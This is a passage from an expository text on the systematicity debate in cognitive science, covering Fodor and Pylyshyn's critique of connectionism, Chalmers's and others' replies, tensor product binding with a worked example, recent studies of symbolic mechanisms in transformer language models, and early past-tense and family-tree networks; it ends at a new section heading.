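Fodor and Pylyshyn say that this confuses two relations. The word "Mary" is literally part of the sentence "John loves Mary", whereas "has a handle" is related to CUP by meaning. If having a handle is part of the definition of a cup, then all cups have handles, but that doesn't make the expression "has a handle" part of the expression CUP. Similarly, "is an unmarried man" is not part of "is a bachelor", although the two apply to the same people. A language could have CUP and "has a handle" as two words without parts, and the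 definition would still hold. Whether a system has complex symbols is therefore a separate question from whether its basic symbols stand for cups or for features such as handles.

Hypernymy, like the handle, is a relation between the things that symbols refer to, not between a symbol and its parts. The set of owls lies inside the set of birds, but the symbol "bird" is not part of the symbol "owl". If a network arranged its vectors for all seven words of the small tree in a perfect hierarchy, it would capture relations of meaning among simple symbols, and Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept all of those relations without weakening their argument. They say outright that systematicity belongs to a language's syntax and not to its vocabulary, since a person can learn what "cat" refers to without knowing what "deciduous conifer" refers to. A taxonomy of simple concepts would therefore not meet their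 challenge, and a network that lacked one could still have symbols with parts.

The argument is less secure for one kind of taxonomy, which they mention in a footnote. Connectionists can represent a general category by a pattern that is part of the pattern for each of its members:

| Concept | Active features |
|---|---|
| animal | breathes, moves |
| bird | breathes, moves, has feathers |
| owl | breathes, moves, has feathers, hoots |

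In the footnote, Fodor and Pylyshyn compare this to a theory of word meaning that Fodor put forward with Jerrold Katz in 1963. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that a representation has constituent structure when its parts have meanings of their own. The owl pattern seems to meet that definition, since it contains the whole animal pattern, which means "animal". A unit that detects "breathes" will respond to owls for much the same reason that the classical machine gets A from "A and B". They would object that most subsets of the features, such as "moves" and "hoots", correspond to no category, but that doesn't rule out the ones that do.

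Such patterns cannot keep track of who does what to whom. Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine a network that represents "John loves Mary" by three features, one each for John as the one acting, for loving, and for Mary as the one acted on. If it also represents "Bill hates Sally", six features are active, and the same six would be active for "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Giving each combination its own feature removes the confusion, but the network then needs about as many features as there are sentences. They cite an estimate by George Miller, who later led the WordNet project, that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

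The same problem arises in the table. Activating "owl" and "bird" together gives breathes, moves, has feathers and hoots, which is the pattern for "owl" alone. The network therefore cannot distinguish the thought that an owl is a bird from the thought that a bird is an owl, or either of them from a plain thought about owls. Its behavior fits the taxonomy, but it cannot state that owls are birds or deny that birds are owls. John McCarthy similarly complained that the room model could not express that a bathroom is a kind of room.

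### Would inheritance be enough?

Property inheritance comes closer to what Fodor and Pylyshyn ask for, because it is a form of inference. If x is a kind of y, and ys have property F, then xs have F, whatever words replace x, y and F. A network with connections from "owl" to "bird" and from "bird" to "breathes" gives the right answer about owls, but each connection is a separate fact about that network. Another network might pass properties down to birds but not to fish, so correct answers about familiar animals would not satisfy them.

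Inheritance among unfamiliar words would be harder for Fodor and Pylyshyn to dismiss. Suppose a network is told once that a muffelet is a kind of dog, and from then on extends any new property of dogs to muffelets. Suppose it also distinguishes this from "a dog is a kind of muffelet", and so does not extend properties of muffelets to dogs. It would then treat inferences of the same form alike, which they say requires structured symbols. That would refute the claim that networks cannot do this, but it would not show which side of the dilemma the network is on. The network might contain a separate part for each of x, y and F, and they would call that an implementation of the classical rule. Settling the question requires evidence about the network's mechanism as well as its answers.

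Fodor and Pylyshyn allow that a symbolic rule might preserve plausibility instead of strict truth, so exceptions such as the penguin do not count against them in principle. But they admit that nobody had a good formal theory of plausible inference, and they describe the project as resting on a "hope".

### Does the argument prove too much?

The philosopher David Chalmers thought that the case against networks had a simple logical flaw. Chalmers (1990), in *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong*, sets it out in four steps:

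1. The argument that networks cannot have compositional meanings contains no clause exempting networks that implement classical machines.
2. So if the argument is correct, it applies to all networks.
3. But networks that implement classical machines do have compositional meanings, as everyone accepts.
4. So the argument is not correct as it stands.

He compares Fodor and Pylyshyn to a scientist who claims to have proved that life could not have arisen on any planet. When someone mentions the Earth, she replies that she meant any planet except the Earth. But any change to her proof that allows for life on Earth may also allow for life on other planets.

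In *Connectionism and compositionality*, Chalmers (1993) locates the weak point of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument in its step from single nodes to patterns spread over many units. They had shown that such a pattern can lack meaningful parts, but they needed to show that it must. In their example, each concept has a fixed place in the network, so "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" switch on the same units. Chalmers points out that the places need not be fixed. When a network implements a classical machine, the same symbol can occupy different places at different times. Other networks might change a concept's pattern according to its role without implementing a classical machine.

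A defender can say that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was always about non-classical systems, so networks that implement classical ones were exempt from the start. That is probably what they meant, since they say plainly that a network can run a symbolic machine. Chalmers considers this reading and replies that it assumes the point at issue, namely that only classical parts can support compositional meanings. He is right that the reading creates a problem, because the argument then depends on there being no other explanation of systematicity, and their main support for that is that nobody had offered one. Michael Antony (1991), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism*, likewise calls their argument an invalid inference to the best explanation, while accepting that connectionists owe an explanation of systematicity. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, held that the argument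 survives Chalmers's objection but fails for a different reason.

The demand for a mechanism remains, and in 1990 Fodor and Brian McLaughlin made it stricter. They argued that connectionists have to show that systematicity follows as a law, because a network with slightly different wiring might lack it. Chalmers replied that the same is true of a brain, and that what matters is whether normal development reliably leads to a systematic mind. A complete connectionist theory would have to identify a property that makes a network systematic, then show that development produces that property under any reasonable conditions. He conceded that connectionists had done only the first. For a language model, training takes the place of development, so the corresponding test is whether different training runs on ordinary text all produce the same ability.

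Chalmers also questions how much would follow if connectionists did end up implementing symbols. He imagines two behaviourists, Fido and Pavlovian, who tell the first cognitive psychologists that they must either ignore conditioning or merely implement behaviourism. This is a false choice because conditioning is only one part of the mind. Compositionality is also only one part, and Chalmers names categorisation among the abilities for which it seems relatively unimportant. A network could then group owls with birds by similarity and still use something like symbols to reason from "every bird" to "every owl".

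### Does implementation matter?

In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) instead accept that connectionism is a theory of implementation, but deny that this makes it irrelevant to psychology. They argue against what they call autonomy, the assumption that a theorist can describe thinking completely without knowing what carries it out, as a programmer can understand a program without knowing the computer.

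They begin with the speed of neurons, which are so slow that a mental process lasting under a second may have room for only about a hundred steps in sequence. This limit rules out some programs, although Fodor and Pylyshyn had answered that it rules out only the absurd idea that brains implement programs in the way that electronic computers do. For example, a program could add two numbers by repeatedly taking 1 from one of them and adding it to the other. Adding a million to a million this way would take a million steps, yet people do it in less than a second. Even if the true limit is ten or a hundred times higher, it excludes many possible theories of thought.

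Chater and Oaksford also point out that Fodor and Pylyshyn concede that classical rules are not autonomous from their implementation. People who cannot do a task perfectly usually manage something sensible, whereas a program often does nothing when its conditions are not met. Fodor and Pylyshyn suggest that a classical rule could be partly active when its conditions nearly hold, and that what happens then may depend on the implementation. If so, the rules alone do not predict what a person will do.

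The reply is strongest on defaults, which bear on inheritance. When Fred walks past the window at nine, you infer that he is going to buy his newspaper. You would not infer this if it were Christmas Day, someone was mugging him, or he was already reading *The Times*. A symbolic system has to list these exceptions or sort them into types, and the types change with the rule. A road accident might keep Fred from buying his paper, but not from going to work. Chater and Oaksford contrast this with an example from Geoffrey Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart. If you learn that chimpanzees like onions, you will think it more likely that gorillas do too. In a network where the two animals have overlapping patterns, the weight changes that store the fact about chimpanzees also affect gorillas, without a rule. Storing a contrary fact about gorillas overrides the default, and a contrary fact about orang-utans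 can weaken it.

This is a plausible account of how people guess, but it is not inheritance, because the property passes directly from one ape to another without going through "ape", and how far it spreads depends on similarity. A network that works this way will also extend facts about birds to bees if their patterns overlap enough. Symbolic systems can handle some exceptions. Quillian's memory model, for example, could store "cannot fly" with "ostrich". They have difficulty with exceptions that nobody can list in advance. Chater and Oaksford call their own example a toy, but they suspect that the standard symbolic treatment of defaults is unworkable. They conclude that a system whose rules are independent of its implementation may be unable, even in principle, to handle such inferences.

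### How systematic are people?

All four arguments rest on claims about human beings that some philosophers doubt. Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, defines a language as systematic if replacing any word with another of the same grammatical kind always leaves a sentence grammatical. English often fails this test. You can say "John stowed his gear" but not "John put his gear", "Alice showed Martha the book" but not "Alice described Martha the book", and "The basket is full" but not "John is fond". One could assign "put" and "stow" to different kinds, and do the same for every other exception, but then the claim would amount to little more than "language is systematic except when it is not".

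Johnson is just as doubtful that thought is systematic. People cite the systematicity of language as evidence for it, although either could be systematic without the other. Salje (2019), in *Talking Our Way to Systematicity*, agrees that the step from language to thought needs support. Intuition is no better as evidence, because most people also find it obvious that language is systematic, which Johnson doubts. As a possible counterexample, he says he can imagine a small black box inside a large glass sphere, but doubts he can imagine the large sphere inside the small box.

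These examples show that Fodor and Pylyshyn overstated their premise, but not that it is false in the cases their argument depends on. Someone who cannot say "John put his gear" can easily think about John putting his gear somewhere, and the pattern of John and the girl still holds. Experimental evidence also supports them. The conference paper *Systematicity* reports that psychological data strongly support generalisation from structure alone, and that two widely used kinds of network generalised less than people did.

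The premise about inference is harder to defend for categories. Inferring that robins have a property because birds do has the same logical form as inferring that penguins have it, yet people more readily make the inference about robins. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that people have a uniform underlying competence and that other factors interfere with it. That may be true, but they would then lack the uniform performance that was supposed to be evidence of the competence.

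McLaughlin returned to the dispute two decades later in *Systematicity redux* (2009), replying to those who said that there was nothing to explain or that they could not understand the claim. He defines systematicity more carefully, aiming to make clear that thought has it, and concludes that any connectionist alternative to symbols must still meet the challenge. He does not assess the connectionist attempts to do so. His reply is the right response to general scepticism, but it leaves open what would count as meeting the challenge. According to Blackmon, Byrd and colleagues, any complete scheme of representation, classical or not, can explain systematicity. If classicists answer that the other schemes do so in an unprincipled way, the argument is no longer mainly about evidence.

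That may be why neither side gave way. In *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), Niklasson and van Gelder listed several networks that supposedly met the challenge, but knew of no major classicist who had conceded the point in print. Queloz's *Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025) argues that separating four senses of "the systematicity of thought" can defuse the original conflict, but that connectionist models still fail to meet a harder version of the challenge. Fodor and Pylyshyn had also made a claim in 1988 that was easier to test. They wrote that nobody had given any indication of how a network could get the benefits of structured symbols without implementing them. Smolensky was already trying to show how, using tensor products.

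## Can a vector have parts that work like symbols?

Fodor and Pylyshyn complained that a set of active features does not record who does what to whom. Adding word vectors has the same defect, because "John" plus "loves" plus "Mary" gives the same total in any order. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) remedies this by multiplying vectors before adding them. He began this work as a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

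The method describes a structure as a set of fillers, each paired with a role. Fillers are the things in the structure, and roles are the positions they occupy. In "John loves Mary", John fills the role of agent, the one who loves, and Mary fills the role of patient, the one on the receiving end. Every filler and every role has a vector of its own. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector. This produces a grid of products, the tensor product (or outer product), written f ⊗ r. The code for the whole structure s is the sum of these grids:

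$$\psi(s)=\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i$$

Most earlier networks used a separate group of units for each position. NETtalk, for example, had seven groups of input units, one for each letter in a seven-letter stretch of text, so an "a" in one position activated different units from an "a" in the next. In a tensor product representation, every unit can help represent every filler in every role.

### "John loves Mary" in four numbers

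Let John be (1, 3) and Mary be (5, 1), and let the role vectors be (1, 1) for agent and (1, −1) for patient. The values are arbitrary. The example leaves out the verb, which would need a third role and therefore role vectors with at least three numbers. Binding gives two grids:

$$\text{John}\otimes\text{agent}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\3&3\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{Mary}\otimes\text{patient}=\begin{pmatrix}5&-5\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

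Their sum is the code for "John loves Mary". Exchanging the two people gives the code for "Mary loves John":

$$\text{John loves Mary}=\begin{pmatrix}6&-4\\4&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{Mary loves John}=\begin{pmatrix}6&4\\4&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

The left column is John plus Mary, so it is the same in both. The right column is the agent minus the patient, so its signs change when John and Mary swap roles. Other role vectors would spread the information less tidily over the four numbers.

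Recovering a filler is called unbinding. To find the agent in "John loves Mary", we multiply each row by the agent vector, add the products, and halve the result. The top row gives (6 − 4)/2 = 1 and the bottom row gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3, so the agent is (1, 3), the vector for John. The same steps applied to "Mary loves John" give (5, 1), the vector for Mary.

This works because halving the agent vector gives a vector u whose product with the agent role is 1 and whose product with the patient role is 0. Writing j and m for the two people, and a and p for the two roles,

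$$(j\,a^{T}+m\,p^{T})\,u=j\,(a\cdot u)+m\,(p\cdot u)=j$$

A suitable u exists for every role if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Smolensky considers this requirement demanding, since n independent vectors need at least n units.

Adding whole sentences together brings Fodor and Pylyshyn's problem back. "John loves Mary" plus "Bill loves Sally" gives the same grid as "John loves Sally" plus "Bill loves Mary", because both sums contain the same four bindings. The method can avoid this by treating each sentence's grid as a filler and binding it to a further role, such as "first sentence", but every extra level multiplies the number of units.

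With the roles hyponym and hypernym in place of agent and patient, the same arithmetic distinguishes "an owl is a bird" from "a bird is an owl", which a pattern of shared features could not do. But the encoding doesn't mark which statement is true or let owls inherit the properties of birds. A network would need additional mechanisms for both.

The method also preserves similarity, as the dot product of two bindings shows:

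$$(f_1\otimes r_1)\cdot(f_2\otimes r_2)=(f_1\cdot f_2)\,(r_1\cdot r_2)$$

If "robin" and "owl" have similar vectors, then "robin as agent" and "owl as agent" are similar too, so facts about one can still carry over to the other. But the same formula implies that if two fillers have nothing in common, their bindings to the agent role have nothing in common either, even though both are agents. Martin and Doumas (2019), in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*, argue that a brain that relied on multiplication for binding could not achieve the compositionality of human thought.

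### Can something that isn't there be a cause?

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, an article first published in 1990, rejected Smolensky's solution. Their central objection concerns causes, and it uses the philosophers' verb "to token", which means to produce an actual occurrence of a symbol. Writing "John loves Mary" tokens "John", since nobody can write the sentence without writing the name. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, quotes their stipulation that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if it is tokened whenever the other is. The argument then runs as follows:

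1. A process can respond to a part of a representation only if that part is present whenever the whole is.
2. The parts of a tensor product representation need not be present. The grid for "John loves Mary" contains 6, −4, 4 and 2, but not the 1 and 3 that make up John.
3. So no process in the network can respond to John as a part, and the parts cannot explain why thought is systematic.

Fodor and McLaughlin were willing to say that such vectors have constituents "in an extended sense". But they accused Smolensky of confusing a vector that represents a structure with one that has that structure.

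Smolensky grants in his reply that only the activities of the units have causal effects. He had already written in 1990 that operations on a structure, such as removing the top item from a stack, would be mathematical relations between patterns and not steps carried out over time. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) summarises Smolensky's position as the claim that the vectors encode symbolic trees, whose structure explains compositionality "acausally". To Fodor this sounded like a free lunch. On Smolensky's view, a theorist uses the tree to describe which function the network computes and the numbers to explain how the network computes it. He still held this view in 2012, when he described his research in *Symbolic Functions From Neural Computation* as an attempt to compute symbolic functions "without computing over the symbols".

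The dispute is about step 1. Aydede points out that it is an empirical claim, and that Fodor and McLaughlin support it only by asking, in effect, how else a process could respond to structure. The small example suggests an answer. Reversing the signs in the right-hand column turns "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John", and does the same for any other pair of people. The operation never produces the vector for John or for Mary. It is sensitive to structure in the way that Fodor and McLaughlin thought required tokened parts, so step 1 is false as a general principle. It could still be true of minds, if the processes behind thought are too complicated to work this way.

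If a vector's parts do work like symbols, the result could be seen as a rival to the symbolic theory or as a version of it. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, calls it a rival, because a system that implements a classical one must match it step by step, and a process that never handles the parts does not do so. Aydede calls it a version, because the theory requires only that representations have structure and that processes respond to that structure, however the system achieves this. Experiments on networks will not settle this disagreement, because it is about a definition.

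Guarini also answers the objection that many different pairs of grids add up to 6, −4, 4 and 2, so it is unclear what makes John and Mary the real parts. He replies that the same problem arises for a classical machine. The string "Jack loves Jill" could also be divided into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", and the machine splits it at the spaces only because its builders wired it to do so. A network can likewise be wired to unbind with some role vectors and not others.

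Fodor and McLaughlin's demand that systematicity follow as a law is harder to dismiss. An engineer who can wire a network to pair "John loves Mary" with "Mary loves John" could just as easily pair "John loves Mary" with *The Last of the Mohicans*. Connectionism as such favors neither pairing. Guarini answers that tensor product networks do favor the systematic one, because a network with the fillers, the roles and the means to bind them can form every combination. This is correct, but it doesn't explain why a network or a brain would come to have that design.

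### Designed structure

For a long time, the evidence for tensor products came from systems designed to use them. In the simulations in *Systematicity*, for example, tensor networks overcame the limits on generalisation that the same researchers had found in two ordinary kinds of network, but the tensor networks had built-in support for relations.

*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky and other researchers, 2024) applied the method to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) describe the result as a theoretical demonstration that an algorithm built on tensor products can account for in-context learning,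 so transformers could in principle work that way. This answers the charge that networks cannot process structure, but it does not show what networks learn in training.

Neural networks now excel at language, mathematics and computer code. McCoy and colleagues point out that researchers have traditionally modelled these domains with symbols. The question has therefore shifted from whether such networks can handle symbols to how they do it.

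### Variables that training produced

A transformer keeps a vector for each word of the text so far and updates it in every layer. Components called attention heads move information between words. For each word, a head assigns weights to the earlier words and adds a weighted mixture of their information to that word's vector.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for symbols in Llama3-70B, an openly available model. Its task was to infer an abstract rule from examples. Suppose the prompt contains "lamp river river" and then "stone cup". The pattern is ABB, so the next word should be "cup". After "lamp river lamp" the pattern is ABA, and the answer is "stone". The words themselves are irrelevant. Yang and colleagues identified three kinds of attention head that work in sequence:

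- Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, convert each word into a variable such as A or B, according to which other words it matches.
- Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, work out which variable should come next.
- Retrieval heads, in the later layers, find the word that has this variable in the current sequence.

Nobody designed these heads. Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning in neural networks depends on symbolic mechanisms that emerge in training.

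In a follow-up, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns, using meaningless tokens as words. Webb had also worked on the earlier study, so this is not a fully independent check. To locate the variables, Li and Webb compared pairs of examples with different patterns but the same last word, such as "lamp river river" and "river lamp river". They copied the output of individual heads from the model's run on one example into its run on the other and measured the effect on the answer. Three heads in the first layer had the expected effect, and at the third word these heads gave most weight to the earlier word that matched it.

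The other two kinds of head did not appear. Instead, the small models held the two new words in separate parts of the final vector. Under one pattern, the later layers rotated these parts so that the other word was where the model reads out its answer. The study confirms one of Yang and colleagues' three components and shows that a network can apply a rule without the other two. Li and Webb suspect that the missing heads would appear with a greater variety of rules.

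Their main causal test exchanges the variables directly. They averaged the model's vectors at the third word over many ABA examples, which gave a vector for A, and did the same with ABB examples for B. In a new ABA example they then subtracted the A vector and added the B vector, leaving the words unchanged:

$$z\leftarrow z-\hat e_A+\hat e_B$$

If the model uses the variable, it should now answer as though the pattern were ABB. The proportion of cases in which it does so is the flip rate. This depended heavily on how varied the training data were:

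| What varied in training | Least varied data | Most varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct examples | near 0% (200 examples) | 100% (100,000 or more) |
| Size of vocabulary | 0% (50 words) | close to 100% (500 or more) |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 5% (2 rules) | 95% (10 rules) |
| Share of words that always had the same role | near 0% (all words) | 98% (no words) |

The last row matters most for the wider debate. When every word always had the same role in training, the models still answered ordinary test questions almost perfectly, but their flip rate was near zero. They had learned which words go with which role and did not use a variable to answer. When the researchers reversed the roles at test time, models with a small vocabulary failed, while those with a larger vocabulary still succeeded. Longer training also helped models with only 50 or 100 words. These models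 first found a solution without variables, but their flip rate rose sharply if training continued long after they had mastered the task.

Changing the architecture made almost no difference to the flip rate. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seemed suited to symbols, and the rate stayed at 100% in two variants and about 90% in a third. A plain layered network without attention also reached 100% in all five runs, although it took about 40,000 training steps to learn the task, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer.

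They repeated the experiment with a task that requires binding. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the model should answer "tall". Feng and Steinhardt had found earlier that language models solve such problems by adding the same abstract identifier to the vectors of an entity and its attribute. The small models learned to do this too, and swapping the identifiers changed the answer in every case. When each word in training appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute, swapping them changed the answer in 44% of cases.

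These flip rates are impressive, but they involve very few variables. With only two rules, "the third word is a B" and "the pattern is ABB" are equivalent. A high flip rate therefore shows that the model has a switch that doesn't depend on particular words, but not that it has symbols it can combine freely into larger structures.

### Replacing a model's vectors with an equation

McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, tested for larger structures. Their method fits a tensor product equation to a trained network's vectors:

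$$E=W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

W and b convert the grid into a vector of the right size. The researchers choose which fillers and roles to look for, and a fitting procedure finds the numbers. They then replace the network's own vectors with the ones from the equation. If the network still gives the right output, the equation has captured the information needed to produce it.

An equation of this kind fits poorly if its roles are wrong. Ten networks had learned to reverse lists of letters. An equation whose roles combined each letter's distance from both ends of the list reproduced their output at least 99.98% of the time. Counting only from the right did nearly as well, but counting only from the left did poorly. In a wider set of list tasks, roles based on a letter's neighbours also did worse than the two-ended roles, even though there were 729 of them and only 21 two-ended roles.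 Having many adjustable quantities therefore does not explain the good fits.

McCoy and colleagues examined the vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence or list in seven language models. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", an equation with the roles subject, verb and object let a separate decoder reconstruct the sentence perfectly. To test whether a language model uses this information, they replaced the vectors for the varying part of the prompt in every layer of GPT-OSS-20b and had the model itself answer. Its accuracy changed by at most 2.36 percentage points on average across six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar.

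They also edited single bindings, as one might replace John with Bill in the grid above. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the binding of "polite" to the place beside the object and added its binding to the place beside the subject. GPT-OSS then behaved as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Edits succeeded 98% of the time when they moved an adjective, 89% when they moved a longer phrase such as "near the gardener", and 98% when they swapped two numbers in an arithmetic problem. The average success rate over 31 types of edit was 90.3%.

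This is the best evidence so far against Fodor and McLaughlin's causal premise. The edit changes every number in a vector by a precise amount, so the part it replaces has no location of its own, yet replacing it usually changes behaviour as predicted.

McCoy and colleagues checked whether the model simply has a separate code for each combination, such as "polite beside the subject", as in the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised. They withheld some combinations while fitting the equation, then tested it on them. If the codes were unrelated, the equation could place the leftover words correctly only by chance, which would be one time in six with three unfamiliar combinations. It did substantially better than chance on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic, so the model builds most of these codes from reusable parts.

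One of the six tasks involves something close to a taxonomy. Given "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters", the model had to conclude that no gamblers are polite agents. GPT-OSS scored 76% on such problems, its lowest score, and the equation reproduced its performance closely. But the prompt states that all gamblers are painters, whereas a model can learn in training that owls are birds. A model could represent stated premises as bindings and its general knowledge of categories in some other form, such as a linear map from each word to its hypernym.

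### Approximately symbolic

McCoy and colleagues take their results to support Smolensky's 1988 position that networks approach symbolic systems without quite becoming them, partly because the edits succeed only about 90% of the time. This is weak evidence, because an edit can also fail on a perfectly symbolic model if the fitted equation describes the model slightly inaccurately.

Their other, better reason comes from a decoder they trained to reconstruct complex sentences from the vector for the full stop in GPT-OSS's middle layer. The decoder was right 71% of the time on the model's own vectors and 96% of the time on the equation's vectors, which it had not been trained on. It had evidently learned to rely on a structure that is clearer in the equation's vectors than in the model's own.

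No one knows what the blur consists of. McCoy and colleagues allow that it may be noise, like the bouncing contacts of Touretzky's thermostat, in which case a symbolic description leaves out nothing of interest. They think it more likely that the departures from symbols help the network combine rules with statistical knowledge. Smolensky's theory depends on something like this being true, but the experiments do not yet test it. They also do not explain how ordinary networks arrive at such vectors without a component that computes tensor products.

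Fodor and McLaughlin's charge of neutrality has held up better than their argument about causes. Li and Webb found that the same transformer may or may not develop variables, depending on its training data, so the architecture permits both outcomes. Reusable parts in a model's vectors do not guarantee systematic behaviour. McCoy and colleagues cite networks trained on sentences in which "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject, which often made mistakes when it was the object. They suggest that a network may develop orderly codes only for the combinations in its training data. If that is right, a language model could handle "is a kind of" much like a rule among familiar animals and still fail with an unfamiliar one, such as a muffelet.

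## What did the early networks learn about rules and categories?

The suspicion that a network follows a rule only on familiar examples dates from the 1980s, when connectionists trained small networks and examined the resulting weights. These networks are tiny by present standards, which makes it possible to work out why they behaved as they did.

### The past tense

Children learning English often get worse at the past tense before they get better. They begin with a few forms, mostly irregular and mostly correct, such as "came" and "went". Later they say "comed" or "camed", and they can add "-ed" to a verb they have never heard. If an experimenter convinces them that "rick" describes an action, they tend to say "ricked". The correct irregular forms return later still.

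Many linguists concluded that a child in the middle stage has acquired a rule. In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland proposed in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* that a child's past tenses could instead follow a pattern because many verbs share the same connections. Similarly, a honeycomb is regular because balls of wax press against each other, even though the wax contains no description of the pattern.

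Their network has 460 input units for the sounds of a verb and 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense. Each unit stands for a sequence of three sound features, such as stop, vowel, nasal, which occurs in "came". Every input unit connects directly to every output unit, giving 211,600 weights that all start at zero. If an output unit is off when it should be on, the program adds 1 to the weight from each active input unit, and it subtracts 1 from those weights if the output unit is on when it should be off.

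A miniature version with eight units shows how the middle stage arises. Each input pattern has one active unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to keep the first two and exchange 7 and 8, so that 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. The one exception, 1-4-7, stays the same. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on the exception and one regular pattern, and after 20 rounds it usually got both right. They then trained it on all 18 patterns. After ten more rounds it wrongly applied the rule to the exception, because 17 of the 18 training patterns pushed the weights towards the rule. Once the network made few mistakes on the regular patterns, they hardly changed the weights, and it gradually learned the exception, so that after 500 rounds it handled both.

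The full simulation followed the same course. Rumelhart and McClelland trained the network for ten rounds on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular. Then they added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained it for another 190 rounds. For about 20 rounds after the change, forms like "gived" were stronger than the correct irregular forms, and then they faded. By the end, the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

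Its results on 72 regular verbs that it had never received are harder to read, and the two sides counted them differently:

| Forms that the network produced strongly | Number of verbs |
|---|---|
| only the correct one | 48 |
| the correct one and at least one wrong one | 12 |
| only wrong ones | 6 |
| none | 6 |

Rumelhart and McClelland counted 60 successes for their network, while Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism*, counted 24 failures. Both totals are right, because the 12 verbs with competing forms can be counted as either. The network also produced "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling" without being trained on either verb, but it produced "membled" for "mail", which no English speaker would say.

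The deepest objection in Pinker and Prince's 1988 critique is that the English past-tense rule adds an ending to a stem, whatever the stem sounds like. Rumelhart and McClelland's network has no variable for "stem", only links between particular sounds. It produced no strong response for the ordinary verbs "jump" and "pump", apparently because too few of their sounds had built up the right links. Rumelhart and McClelland had pointed out that young children in a 1958 experiment gave the regular form for only 51% of invented verbs. Pinker and Prince answered that children grow into adults, and that every adult can produce the past tense of "soak".

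Other objections concern what the network receives and what it could learn:

- "Ring" and "wring" sound the same but have different past tenses, "rang" and "wrung". A network that receives only sounds has to treat them alike.
- In baseball a batter "flied out", not "flew out", because this verb comes from the noun "fly ball". Speakers are sensitive to where a verb comes from as well as to its sound.
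- The network could learn to reverse every word, turning "pit" into "tip", as easily as it learns to leave words unchanged. No human language has such a rule.

The critique of the learning curve is the most damaging to the model as a theory of how children learn. The share of regular verbs in the training data jumped from 20% to 80% exactly when performance on irregular verbs fell. Pinker and Prince found in transcripts of children's speech that this share stayed near 50% before and during the stage when children say "comed". The model's middle stage therefore came largely from the order in which its designers supplied the verbs.

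Some of these objections apply only to this network. A better code for sounds would remove some of them, and adding information about meaning would separate "ring" from "wring". Pinker and Prince also sketched a program that learns explicit rules, gives them strengths and lets them compete. It too would produce errors like "speaked", so such errors cannot show whether a child has rules. The missing variable is a more general problem. It also affects property inheritance, because that rule applies to any category. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), looking back after 25 years, thought it unclear who had won the debate, but found that the model had shifted research on language towards its statistical structure.

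### Features that nobody supplied

Rumelhart and McClelland chose the features of sound themselves, and a network with no layer between input and output cannot learn better ones. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, wanted a network to learn its own features. He drew two family trees with the same shape, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people. Twelve relationships, such as "father", "aunt" and "nephew", yield 104 facts about these people, including that Colin's aunts are Margaret and Jennifer.

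The input consists of one active unit for a person, out of 24, and one for a relationship, out of 12. This code says nothing about who resembles whom. The person's signal passes through a group of six units and the relationship's signal through another six. The two then combine in a layer of 12 units, pass through a further six, and reach 24 output units, one for each possible answer. Hinton trained the weights by backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, working backwards from the output. The change in the weight from unit i to unit j is

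$$\Delta w_{ji}=-\varepsilon\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_j}\,y_i$$

where E is the error, x_j is the total input to unit j, y_i is the activity of unit i, and ε sets the size of the step.

After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, Hinton examined the six units for people. One mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded which branch of the family a person belonged to. The training facts don't include generations or branches. The network learned these features because they make the answers easier to compute. If a relationship links people of the same generation, for example, one connection can serve many facts about husbands, wives, brothers and sisters. None of the six units encoded the person's sex, which is useless for finding the answer because a relationship such as "aunt" already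 determines the answer's sex.

Hinton then tested the network on the four facts he had left out. It got all four right in one run and three right in a second run that started from different random weights. Simple association could not have done this, because the person in each test case had appeared in training with other answers but never with the correct one, so the direct correlation favored the wrong answers.

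The test used only four facts, and the network had already been trained on many other facts about the same people. The input unit for a person from a third family would have had untrained weights. Hinton noted a deeper problem, which was that no theory specified which generalisations a learner should draw from a set of examples, so he could show only that the network's generalisations matched the ones people make. Still, his result weakens the idea that a learner needs labelled categories before it can use them.

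### Categories from word order

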